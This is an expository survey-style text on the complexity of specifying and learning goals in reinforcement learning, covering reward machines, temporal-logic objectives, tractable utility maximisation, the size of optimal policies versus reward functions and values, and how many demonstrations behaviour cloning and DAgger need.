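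Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write the aim directly as an automaton, a device with a finite number of memory states that moves between them when certain events happen. A reward machine consists of a set of memory states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a rule $\delta$ for the next memory state and a rule $\rho$ for the reward. The planner pairs every state of the environment with every memory state and solves

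$$V^*(s,u) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[\rho(u,s') + \gamma V^*(s',u')\big], \qquad u' = \delta(u,s')$$

This is the Bellman equation with $(s,u)$ in place of $s$. For the aim "collect a parcel, then deliver it", the automaton needs three memory states: nothing done, parcel collected, parcel delivered. In the grid of 10,000 cells, the product has 30,000 states, so planning takes about three times as long as for a single goal.

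Reward machines can express any pattern that a fixed, finite memory can recognise, including sequences, loops and conditions. But their rewards are fixed numbers, so they can't represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proposes a generalisation that can.

### Visiting 20 rooms

The product is small only if the aim needs little memory. Suppose the robot has to visit 20 rooms in the grid in any order, as quickly as possible. Listing the rooms takes only 280 bits, but the automaton must record which ones the robot has visited, so it needs $2^{20}$, or about a million, memory states. With 10,000 cells, the product has about $10^{10}$ states. At a billion look-ups per second, one sweep of value iteration takes 42 seconds, and a route of 1,000 steps would need about 1,000 sweeps, or nearly 12 hours.

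If the robot has to visit the rooms in a fixed order, the automaton needs only 21 memory states and the product has 210,000 states. When speed doesn't matter, the robot can follow any fixed order and still achieve the original aim, so the large memory is needed only to find the fastest route.

A planner can also exploit the structure of the problem. If the result of every move is certain, it can first compute the distances between rooms by searching outward from each of the 20 rooms. It then needs to track only which rooms the robot has visited and which one it visited last. That leaves about 21 million combinations, which a computer can process in about a second. The number still grows exponentially with the number of rooms, and with 40 rooms the same method takes about 20 days at a billion steps per second. Finding the shortest route is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which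 is NP-hard, although specialised programs often solve much larger instances.

Bacchus and colleagues prove that their expansion multiplies the number of states by at most $2^L$, where $L$ is the total length of the formulas. They also show that simple aims can need this much memory. To reward the agent whenever some event happened exactly $n$ steps ago, the planner must track which of the last $n$ steps included the event, which takes $2^n$ labels. Crossing the grid without revisiting a cell takes far more memory, since the robot has to remember every cell it has visited.

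Without a good summary of the past, the planner has to work with complete histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies decisions about consumption, identifies the growth of these histories over time as the core difficulty in evaluating plans. One response is to compute actions only for histories that occur. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for agents that must earn reward while limiting costs. Its method uses the achievable combinations of future reward and cost to compute the action probabilities for a given history on request, so the designer doesn't have to store a policy for every possible history.

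### Aims in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that extend over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", so a designer can write "eventually visit room 1, and eventually visit room 2, and never enter the stairwell". LTL formulas are short and fairly easy to read, but the automaton for a formula can be very large.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, studied how hard it is to check whether a partly random program satisfies an LTL formula. For concurrent programs, where a scheduler chooses which process moves next much as an agent chooses actions, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They proved that the problem is complete for double exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst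 case. For scale, $2^{2^n}$ is about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and about $10^{19}$ for $n = 6$. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic, so that each history leads to a single memory state. Many formulas stay far below this bound, including the one for the 20 rooms, which needs only a single exponential.

These results assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied agents that must learn by trial and error instead. They proved that such an agent can be guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability, after a finite number of interactions, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the history satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 200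 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the stairwell" do not.

Their proof uses two very similar worlds. In each, the agent has two actions that usually leave it where it is. In the first world, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, and action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second world, the actions are swapped. An agent that keeps choosing the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, while one that keeps choosing the wrong action never reaches it. Until the agent sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is right. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a transition, and however many attempts the agent gets, a small enough $p$ makes them almost useless.

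Discounted reward avoids this problem by making the distant future unimportant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, the right action has a value of only about 0.0001 in this example, so a wrong guess loses almost nothing. But an owner who cares about eventually reaching the goal would not accept that answer. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a similar compromise in several methods for learning LTL aims, which optimise a substitute whose optimal policy matches the original formula's only in a limit that the settings can't reach. Assuming more about the environment can also avoid the problem. If the agent knows that $p$ is at least 0.001, it has a 99% chance of seeing a transition within 5,000 attempts.

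### Many decisions with one utility function

Temporal logic divides histories into successes and failures. Economists more often use a utility function that assigns a number to a whole collection of outcomes, such as everything a household buys. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which of these functions an agent can maximise in a reasonable time.

His agent makes $n$ decisions, each with an outcome between 0 and 1, and the outcomes may depend on chance. Given a menu of lotteries, it always picks one that maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function $u(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. The possible menus must include every pair of lotteries and every *product menu*, in which the agent can choose separately for each decision. A product menu with 50 decisions and two options each lists only 100 lotteries but offers $2^{50}$ combinations. A computer program must be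 able to make the agent's choices in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

Camara's first theorem adds the assumption that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset the money comes from. If P differs from NP, the utility function must then be a sum of separate terms, $u(x) = u_1(x_1) + \ldots + u_n(x_n)$. An agent with this utility function can make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be indifferent to risk, because any other attitude to risk would make the value of one asset depend on the rest of the portfolio.

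One of Camara's examples shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is the largest of the $x_i$. Its choices can encode the NP-hard problem of finding the variable setting that satisfies the most clauses in a logical formula with $m$ clauses of two variables each. For each variable, the agent chooses between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery. A random draw selects one clause, and each chosen lottery pays one piece of fruit if its setting of the variable satisfies that clause. The agent gets fruit whenever at least one of its lotteries pays, so its expected utility is the share of clauses that its choices satisfy, and an agent that always chooses the best combination has solved the logical problem.

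Without the symmetry assumption, some links between decisions are possible. Suppose a household chooses one of 10 places to live and then one of 5 options for each of 100 products, and the value of each product depends only on the place. The household can find the best options for each place and then compare the places, which takes 5,000 evaluations instead of $10 \times 5^{100}$. Camara's second theorem limits how densely such links can connect the decisions as the number of decisions grows, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about the difficulty of satisfiability. His third theorem, a partial converse, shows that an agent can efficiently maximise utility functions within this limit on product menus.

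The conclusions depend heavily on the range of menus. If every menu lists only two or three complete plans, the agent can evaluate each plan and pick the best, whether or not the utility function is separable. If there is no risk and more of everything is always better, the agent can take the largest amount in each decision. The theorems are also asymptotic, so for any fixed number of decisions they do not rule out exact maximisation. If P equals NP, the first theorem's argument no longer restricts the utility function.

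The assumption of exact maximisation matters most. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) responds to the objection that worst cases are rare. He says that a program that chooses optimally 99% of the time may be perfectly reasonable, but the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. He also proves, under another standard assumption in complexity theory, that for many objectives no fast program can both maximise the expected value of some utility function and guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. Yet some fast approximate methods guarantee at least half of that payoff.

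These theorems apply to policies as well as planners. A rule that maps menus to choices is a policy, so if no fast program can make certain choices, no training method can produce a fast policy that makes them. But the approximation result gives designers a reason to specify some behaviour by a policy. A good approximate policy may not maximise any utility function exactly, and replacing it with a fast program that does could lower the payoff as measured by the designer's own utility function. Camara's agent commits to all its choices before seeing any outcomes, so his theorems don't directly cover agents that can adapt to outcomes as they see them.

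### What a learned policy has to remember

A policy learned from demonstrations avoids the search for a good plan, but it still needs to remember the relevant past. Suppose the robot learns from recordings of an expert who takes any available milk unless they already have some. The expert takes milk from the pantry in half the recordings where the pantry has some. A learner without memory can only copy this frequency, so it ends up with exactly one bottle half the time, while the expert succeeds three times in four. More recordings don't fix this, but one bit of memory does, provided the learner discovers what to store in it.

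Memory also matters when an agent makes several attempts and only the best one counts. After a good first attempt, for example, it can take risks on the next without lowering its score. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that policies that depend only on the current state, the step and the attempt number can do worse than policies with memory by a constant factor.

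With 20 rooms, the learner only needs a counter to track its progress if the expert always follows the same route. But if the robot might start anywhere, or doors might close on the way, the best next move can depend on exactly which rooms it has visited. There are 184,756 different sets of 10 visited rooms, and each run passes through only one of them, so a learner that treats every set separately would need at least that many example runs to see them all. A learner that can represent "go to the nearest room not yet visited" might need only a few, if the expert follows that rule.

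Neural networks with recurrent memory can learn what to store, but they need a training signal to do so. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward marks the moments when the memory should change from tasks in which it doesn't. Giving the agent the correct state of the reward machine removes the problem, because that state and the present observation together contain everything relevant. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a more general problem, in which both the next observation and the reward can depend on the whole history, so remembering only what determines the reward is not enough.

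When the reward machine is known, learning a model and planning with it can take far fewer interactions than learning action values directly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) compares three methods on its four largest test problems. Its own method, which learns how the environment works separately from the memory states, needed between 3,800 and 5,800 interactions. A method that also learns a model but doesn't separate the two needed over 100,000, and one that learns action values without a model needed between 500,000 and 10 million. The separation helps because a wall is in the same place whichever rooms the robot has visited, so the agent needs to discover it only once. These agents were given the aim and learned by trial and error, whereas a learner that has only demonstrations must also infer the aim or the policy's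 memory from them.

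## Small reward functions with large optimal policies, and the reverse

Planning can take a lot of computing, but a designer may have to do it only once. Even a very large computation is worthwhile if it produces a policy that fits in memory and picks each action quickly.

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed computing a robot's policy in advance. This policy, which he called a universal plan, gives a suitable reaction to every situation the robot might meet on the way to its goal, so the robot doesn't have to plan again when something unexpected happens. Matthew Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989) that such plans would nearly always be too large to build.

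Ginsberg argued by counting possible policies. If a robot perceives $n$ yes-or-no features and chooses between two actions, there are $2^{2^n}$ possible policies, so telling them all apart takes $2^n$ bits, or about a billion bits with 30 features. Describing one logic gate and its connections in a circuit of the necessary size takes around 50 bits, so almost every policy needs a circuit of about 20 million gates. With 50 features, almost every policy needs about 12 trillion gates.

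This count is correct, but it applies to policies picked at random. An optimal policy comes from a reward function and a model. If these take 1,000 bits together, there are at most $2^{1000}$ optimal policies once the designer fixes a rule for breaking ties. Each has a short description, consisting of the reward function, the model and a planning program. Counting therefore can't rule out that every world with a short description has an optimal policy that is both small and fast. Ruling that out requires a proof that some of these short descriptions are slow to run and have no fast equivalent of reasonable size.

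### Unlimited computing in advance

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, published the same year as Schoppers's proposal, contains the earliest such result. It shows that, most likely, some POMDPs have no small, fast optimal policy, however long the designer computes beforehand.

The planning problem with a hidden clause, in the version where the agent and a coin take turns setting the variables, shows what "most likely" depends on. If a small, fast program could always carry out the optimal policy, then asking whether the agent can guarantee the reward would amount to asking whether there is a small program that succeeds for every sequence of coin tosses. That question switches only once from "there is" to "for every", while the original alternates between them with every pair of variables.

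In the polynomial hierarchy, complexity theorists sort questions by the number of these switches. NP is the first level, and questions with one switch belong to the second. PSPACE allows the number of switches to grow with the size of the input. If small, fast programs always existed, the second level would contain all of PSPACE, which hardly any theorist believes.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) shows that even without hidden information, some MDPs with short descriptions have optimal policies that take more than polynomial space to represent, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all its levels above some point are the same. A designer who can't store the optimal policy might settle for the best one that fits, so Liberatore also studies the problem of deciding whether an MDP has a policy of a given size and reward.

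### Worlds without small, good policies

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proved a stronger result for factored MDPs, in which the agent sees the whole state. The paper points out that a problem can be hard to solve even when its solution is small. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ may take very long, but the colouring, if one exists, is a short list. Earlier results on factored MDPs left open whether their optimal policies were also small but hard to find.

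Their worlds imitate a conversation in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to some question is "yes". The verifier can flip coins but has only polynomial time. If the answer is "yes", the prover has replies that always convince the verifier; otherwise, the verifier will almost certainly reject, whatever the prover replies. By a well-known theorem, every question in PSPACE has a conversation of this kind.

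In the corresponding MDP, the state is the content of the verifier's memory, and the agent plays the prover by choosing one bit at a time. The agent's action has no effect at steps where the verifier tosses its coin or does a calculation. Each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current state, because the verifier changes its memory in one place at a time. The reward function is very small, since the reward is 1 if a single bit is set, which records whether the verifier has accepted.

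Suppose a small circuit computed a good policy for this world. Anyone could then answer the original question by letting the circuit play the prover several times and checking whether the verifier ever accepts. Together, the circuit and the verifier would form a slightly larger circuit that settles questions in PSPACE. Allender and colleagues assume that no such circuits exist, or formally that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. P/poly contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with one circuit for each input length. It doesn't limit the computation used to design the circuits, so the assumption applies even to a designer with unlimited time.

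The choice of game also rules out decent small policies. The verifier accepts either always or almost never, so even a poor policy could be used to find the answer. Under the same assumption, for infinitely many worlds in the family, no circuit within a given polynomial size limit earns even a millionth of the best possible reward. The result also holds with any polynomial factor in place of the million, and with an exponential factor under a stronger assumption.

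### A world built from logical formulas

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a simpler example from the satisfiability problem with three variables per clause, known as 3-SAT. A state $(\psi, v, k)$ consists of a formula $\psi$ with $n$ clauses over $n$ variables, a setting $v$ of those variables, and a counter $k$. The agent starts with all variables at 0 and $k = 0$, has two actions, 0 and 1, and acts for $n + 2$ steps. The reward is

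$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ satisfies } \psi \text{ and } k = n+1 \\ 1/2 & \text{if } k = 2n+2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent's first action is either to give up (action 0) or to try (action 1). If it gives up, the counter moves straight to $n + 2$ and counts up from there until the agent receives the reward of 1/2. If it tries, the counter moves to 1, and the agent's next $n$ actions set the variables one after another.

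Suppose $n = 3$ and the clauses are "$x_1$", "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". (The formal definition requires three entries per clause, so some entries are repeated.) The first clause requires $x_1$ to be true, the second then requires $x_2$ to be false, and the third requires $x_3$ to be true. An agent that tries and then plays 1, 0, 1 reaches $k = 4$ with a satisfying setting and earns 1 on its fifth and last step. If the last clause has $x_2$ in place of $x_3$, the clauses contradict each other, so trying earns nothing and the agent should give up. At $k = 0$ it moves to 5, then to 6, 7 and 8, and earns 1/2 on the fifth step.

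Choosing the optimal first action therefore requires deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete. But the reward and the next state are very simple to compute. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up the value of each entry, checks whether every clause has a true entry, and compares the counter with two numbers. To compute the next state, it changes one bit and the counter. Feng and Zhong show that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can do both. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through in turn, so constant depth means they take the same few parallel steps however long the formula is.

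They prove a similar gap for neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the reward function and the transitions, but not the optimal first action, unless TC⁰ equals NP. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. The result also holds for transformers, the networks behind most language models, if they have a fixed number of layers and must answer in one pass.

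The policy is large because it has to handle every formula. With three variables there are $6^9$, or about 10 million, ways to fill the nine entries, and with 50 variables there are $10^{300}$. For one fixed formula with 50 variables, an agent that starts at the beginning needs only 51 bits, one for whether to try and 50 for the settings. Similarly, a list of actions is enough in any world without chance and with a known starting point. In the verifier's world, a list isn't enough even if the question is fixed, because the agent has to react to coin tosses.

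### Simple policies with complicated values

Feng and Zhong's second example separates policies from value functions. Each state consists of a logic circuit with $n$ nodes and a value for each node (0, 1 or "unknown"). All values start as unknown. With each action, the agent chooses a node, and if that node's inputs are known, its value becomes known too. The agent earns 1 if the last node, the output, has the value 1.

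Suppose node 1 is the constant 1, node 2 is the constant 0, node 3 is "node 1 or node 2", node 4 is "not node 2", and node 5 is "node 3 and node 4". An agent that names the nodes in order finds the values 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and then collects its reward. In general, the optimal policy is to name the lowest-numbered node whose inputs are known and whose value isn't. A shallow circuit can apply this rule to any state. If the output is 0, the agent earns nothing, but no other policy would earn more.

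The value of the starting state, though, is 1 if the output is 1 and 0 otherwise, so computing it means evaluating the whole circuit, which is P-complete. No network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can do this unless TC⁰ equals P. (Strictly, the reward should come only once, at the end. The published definition pays it at every step after the output becomes 1, so an agent could earn more by skipping nodes that the output doesn't need.)

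An agent can therefore know what to do without knowing how well it will turn out. But if it knows the value of each action, it also knows what to do, because it can pick the action with the highest value. Feng and Zhong use this to prove that, when there aren't too many actions, the optimal action values are never easier to compute than the optimal policy, apart from the shallow circuit needed to compare the action values.

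Zhu, Huang and Russell had already found a gap between models and value functions that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their simplest environment, the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward is 1 when all the bits are 0. The agent can reach all 0s from 1010 in one step but can never reach it from 1011, because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A state's value is therefore positive only if its number of 1s is even, and theorists proved in the 1980s that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can check this for strings of every length.

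Zhu and colleagues compare only the model with the values, but the policy in this world is also simple. The agent should flip the first two 1s it finds, and if only one is left, its choice of action makes no difference.

Their main example, the majority MDP, works similarly. The agent moves along a row of bits, flipping some to match a target, and each flip takes a step. Its reward depends on how many steps remain at the end, so the value depends on how many bits were wrong at the start. A shallow circuit without majority gates can't count the wrong bits, but the policy only has to compare each bit with the target. Feng and Zhong object that the gap is too small to matter for neural networks, since a network with a few layers can count.

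Dong and colleagues (2020), whose work both later papers discuss, measured a function's complexity by the number of straight pieces in its graph. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The transition function has a fixed number of pieces, but the optimal action values need exponentially many.

Repeated doubling shows how this can happen. Suppose each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The graph of this rule has two pieces. If the agent has to bet now on whether the number will be below 1/2 after ten steps, the right bet changes 2,047 times as the starting number goes from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues criticise the measure because it doesn't apply to functions in general. It can also make a function look more complicated than it is. In the betting example, the agent can choose the right bet in all 2,048 intervals by checking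 the starting number's eleventh binary digit.

### Reward functions larger than the policy

It is also easy to construct a reward function that is much larger than its optimal policy. Suppose a robot has to pull one of two levers in each of 10,000 cells. The left lever gives a different ten-digit reward in every cell, and the right lever gives none. Storing the rewards takes about 332,000 bits, while storing the optimal policy, "pull the left lever", takes one.

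But a much smaller reward function leads to the same behaviour, namely 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, this always works. For any policy $\pi$ that picks a single action in each state, the reward function

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

makes $\pi$ optimal and is hardly larger than $\pi$ itself. So although the true reward function can be far larger than the policy, the smallest one that produces the policy can't be. The designer gains little from it, however, because it just restates the policy. If the left levers start to charge a fee, only the true amounts show where pulling them is still worthwhile.

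The model can also be larger than the policy. Feng and Zhong mention worlds with complicated transitions and no reward, where any policy is optimal, and consider such cases atypical and perhaps pathological. But milder versions are common. A thermostat's policy for switching on the heating needs one number, while a good model of how heat moves through the building needs many.

### One rule for a whole domain

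Some planning problems with enormous numbers of states have a short policy that works in every state. In the blocks world, a standard test for planners, an agent moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 possible arrangements, so a table that lists a move for every pair of current arrangement and goal would need about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

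A two-line rule can replace it. Call a block settled if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires. If some block can move directly to its final place on a settled block or on the table, move it there. Otherwise, take any unsettled block from the top of a stack of two or more and put it on the table. This always reaches the goal. David Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) defends reactive agents with a similar example, a program that stacks lettered blocks to spell a word without storing all their arrangements.

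The rule doesn't always find the shortest plan. It moves each unsettled block at most twice, and any plan has to move each of them at least once, so its plans are at most twice as long as necessary. To do better, the agent has to choose carefully which blocks to put on the table, and Gupta and Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (1992) that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. A designer can therefore get a tiny, fast policy, but probably only by accepting some extra moves, a compromise that isn't available in the verifier's world.

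In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, an optimal policy can be far shorter than the list of moves it produces. The player has to move a tower of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, but a short rule generates them all. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always going around the three pegs in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even.

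### From hard families to ordinary tasks

The negative theorems are worst-case results, so they don't show how often an agent will meet a hard case. Feng and Zhong compare the formula in the 3-SAT world to road and weather conditions that a self-driving car can't change. They argue that their results are general because their worlds can encode any problem in NP or P, but those worlds can also encode easy problems.

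Most states are easy even in the 3-SAT world. A random formula with 50 clauses over 50 variables has about 1.4 trillion solutions on average, because each clause with three different variables excludes only one setting in eight. As $n$ grows, almost every formula with $n$ clauses over $n$ variables is satisfiable, so an agent that always tries will nearly always choose the right first action. Random formulas become hard at around 4.3 clauses per variable. The 3-SAT world includes formulas like these, which leave most of the $n$ variables unused, but they are a tiny minority.

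How common the hard cases are thus depends on where the tasks come from. Allender and colleagues note that their question can be chosen so that every small circuit does very badly on a substantial share of states, but such a question is selected for its difficulty. Zhu and colleagues move towards typical cases by adding a randomly drawn condition to the majority MDP, which determines when flipping a bit has any effect. The gap between model and values appears with a probability that approaches 1 as the condition gets longer. However, only the condition is random, and computing the values still requires counting because of how the rest of the MDP is built. They leave open whether a randomly drawn MDP would show the same gap.

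Both groups also ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard tasks such as making a legged robot run or balancing a pendulum. Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on each of five tasks and recorded its behaviour. They then trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units in the main experiment, to reproduce the transitions, the rewards and the agent's estimated action values. In all five tasks, the relative error was much larger for the action values than for the transitions or rewards. Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison and used four tasks, networks of several sizes and between 30,000 and 300,000 recorded steps. In every case, the error was largest for the action values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

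These results agree with the order in the theorems, but they are weak evidence about optimal policies in general. The "optimal" policy and values came from trained agents, so training errors may have made them more irregular than the true ones. A simulated robot also moves very little in one time step, so a network can predict much of the next state by copying the present one. The policy was harder for the small networks to copy, but it was itself computed by a neural network on a single graphics card, so a policy can be harder to represent than the reward function and still be small enough to use. Networks trained on chess can also pick strong moves without searching ahead.

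### Policies that compute before they act

Many of the gaps depend on how long a policy may compute before each action. In the circuit world, a network with a fixed number of layers probably can't tell in one pass whether the output will be 1. If it can write down intermediate results and run again, it only has to evaluate one node per pass, as the optimal policy does. In the bit-string example, a program can go through the string and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the repeated-doubling bet, it can apply the two-piece rule ten times.

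For satisfiability, polynomially many steps are still not enough if P differs from NP. The theorem on the verifier's world also survives, because it covers circuits of any depth as long as their size is polynomial, and such circuits can carry out any computation with polynomially many steps. Without a time limit, a short program is enough in every case:

| What the agent has to compute | In one shallow pass | In polynomially many steps | Without a time limit |
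|---|---|---|---|
| Which node to name next | Small network | Short program | Short program |
| Whether a circuit's output is 1 | No small network, if TC⁰ ≠ P | Short program | Short program |
| Whether a formula is satisfiable | No small network, if TC⁰ ≠ NP | No program, if P ≠ NP | Short program |
| How to convince the verifier | No small circuit, if PSPACE is not in P/poly | No small circuit, under the same assumption | Short program |

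The short programs in the last column can be very slow. Searching through the settings of 50 variables at a billion per second takes up to 13 days, and each additional variable doubles the time. Satisfiability solvers are usually much faster because they rule out many settings at once, and an agent with one can act well in most 3-SAT worlds of that size. Its policy is small because it contains a search, so the agent does at run time the work that a universal plan was supposed to do in advance.

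## How many demonstrations a policy or a reward function needs

A designer who can't write down a policy or a reward function can ask an expert to demonstrate the task and let a learner infer either one. The expert's time is usually expensive, so the number of demonstrations matters. As a first approximation, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies or reward functions the learner chooses between.

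To see why, suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of the learner's $N$ candidate policies is exactly the expert's. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with a recorded action and picks any of the rest. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the expert somewhere in at least a share $\alpha$ of the expert's runs. A given bad candidate survives $n$ independent runs with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\alpha n}$. The probability that any bad candidate survives is therefore below $N e^{-\alpha n}$. To keep it below $p$, the learner needs at most

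$$n = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/p)}{\alpha}$$

runs. In the open grid, a learner that looks for the goal has 10,000 candidates, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9. A learner that fills in a table of moves has $4^{10{,}000}$ candidates, with a logarithm of about 13,900. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,200 runs for the goal and 1.4 million for the table.

Both figures are upper limits. One complete run is enough to learn the goal. If the runs start from random cells, 46,000 of them leave only about 1% of starting cells unseen, so the table needs far fewer than 1.4 million.

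The gap between 9 and 13,900 comes from the assumption of a single goal. If each cell could have any of four reward levels, there would be $4^{10{,}000}$ reward functions, as many as there are policies, and the advantage of learning a reward function would disappear. It would also disappear if the policy learner considered only the 10,000 policies that each lead to a single cell, although writing down those policies requires planning.

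A robot that learns goals also has to know the map. As with storage, an unknown maze would cancel nearly all its advantage, since the logarithm of the number of possible maps is about 13,700. But the robot can find the walls by driving around instead of learning them from the expert.

### Errors that compound

The formula above counts whole runs. Early analyses of behavioural cloning counted single actions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's errors can compound. A policy that makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over a horizon of $H$ steps (they write the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$). With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with an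 average of 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

For example, suppose a robot learns to follow a painted line from recordings that never show how to get back to the line after losing it. The robot goes wrong on the first step in 10% of its runs, and otherwise follows the line perfectly. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate on the expert's path is only 0.1%. But when it goes wrong at the start, it is lost for all 100 steps, so it averages 10 mistakes per run. If it had the same 0.1% error rate at every step, it would average about 5 mistakes per run, because on average it would lose the line about halfway through.

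The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner first clones the expert from recordings. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labeled situations to its data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The data soon include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

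The guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, the total loss of one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most about $uH\varepsilon$, plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the learner visited during training. A wrong move in the open grid wastes at most two steps, so with $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first term is 0.2 steps. Next to a cliff, one wrong move can ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound is no better than for cloning.

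Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods on both. A person labeled the situations in the race, and a near-optimal planner labeled those in Super Mario. A planner can label as many situations as computing time allows, but a person has to say what they would do in situations they would normally never get into, which takes time and may be hard to do well.

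### Counting whole runs

For a long time, theorists took compounding error as evidence that cloning needs far more data on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this often isn't true. They studied the usual form of cloning, which maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. If the expert is deterministic and the candidates include the expert's policy, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

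$$\frac{8R \ln(2N/p)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-p$, where $R$ is the most total reward that a run can earn. The horizon does not appear in this formula. A robot that earns 1 for reaching the goal has the same bound whether the trip takes 10 steps or 1,000. If it can earn up to 1 at every step, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. They behave identically until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Recordings of the expert therefore show how often the learner will go wrong on its own, and each run that goes wrong loses at most $R$. The robot on the painted line goes wrong in 10% of its runs and can lose 100 steps in each, which again gives a bound of 10 steps. The older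 bound is correct for a fixed error rate per step, but it doesn't show how that rate depends on the length and number of the recorded runs.

The horizon still matters if the number of candidates grows with it. A learner that fits a separate policy table for each of 100 steps has $4^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates, and the logarithm of that number is 100 times larger than for a single table. With rewards at every step, the number of runs needed then grows quadratically with the horizon, and no method that relies only on recordings can avoid this. Querying the expert helps here because it replaces $R$ in the bound with the reward lost to a single error, $u$.

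Foster and colleagues prove that when all steps share one policy, querying the expert can't improve the bound for some sets of candidate policies. Their example is a world with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. They also construct worlds where interaction helps a lot. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can correct any error, so a learner that queries the expert never has to learn the pattern. In another, the learner can visit a state that reveals which policy the expert follows. The expert never goes there, so recordings of the expert don't include that state, and DAgger doesn't search for it either.

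Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. With total reward rescaled to a fixed range, policies cloned from experts in a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider did not fall further behind the expert as runs got longer. The gap did grow with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert network needing more complicated weights to handle longer strings of brackets. In each experiment, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could always represent a policy that matched the expert's.

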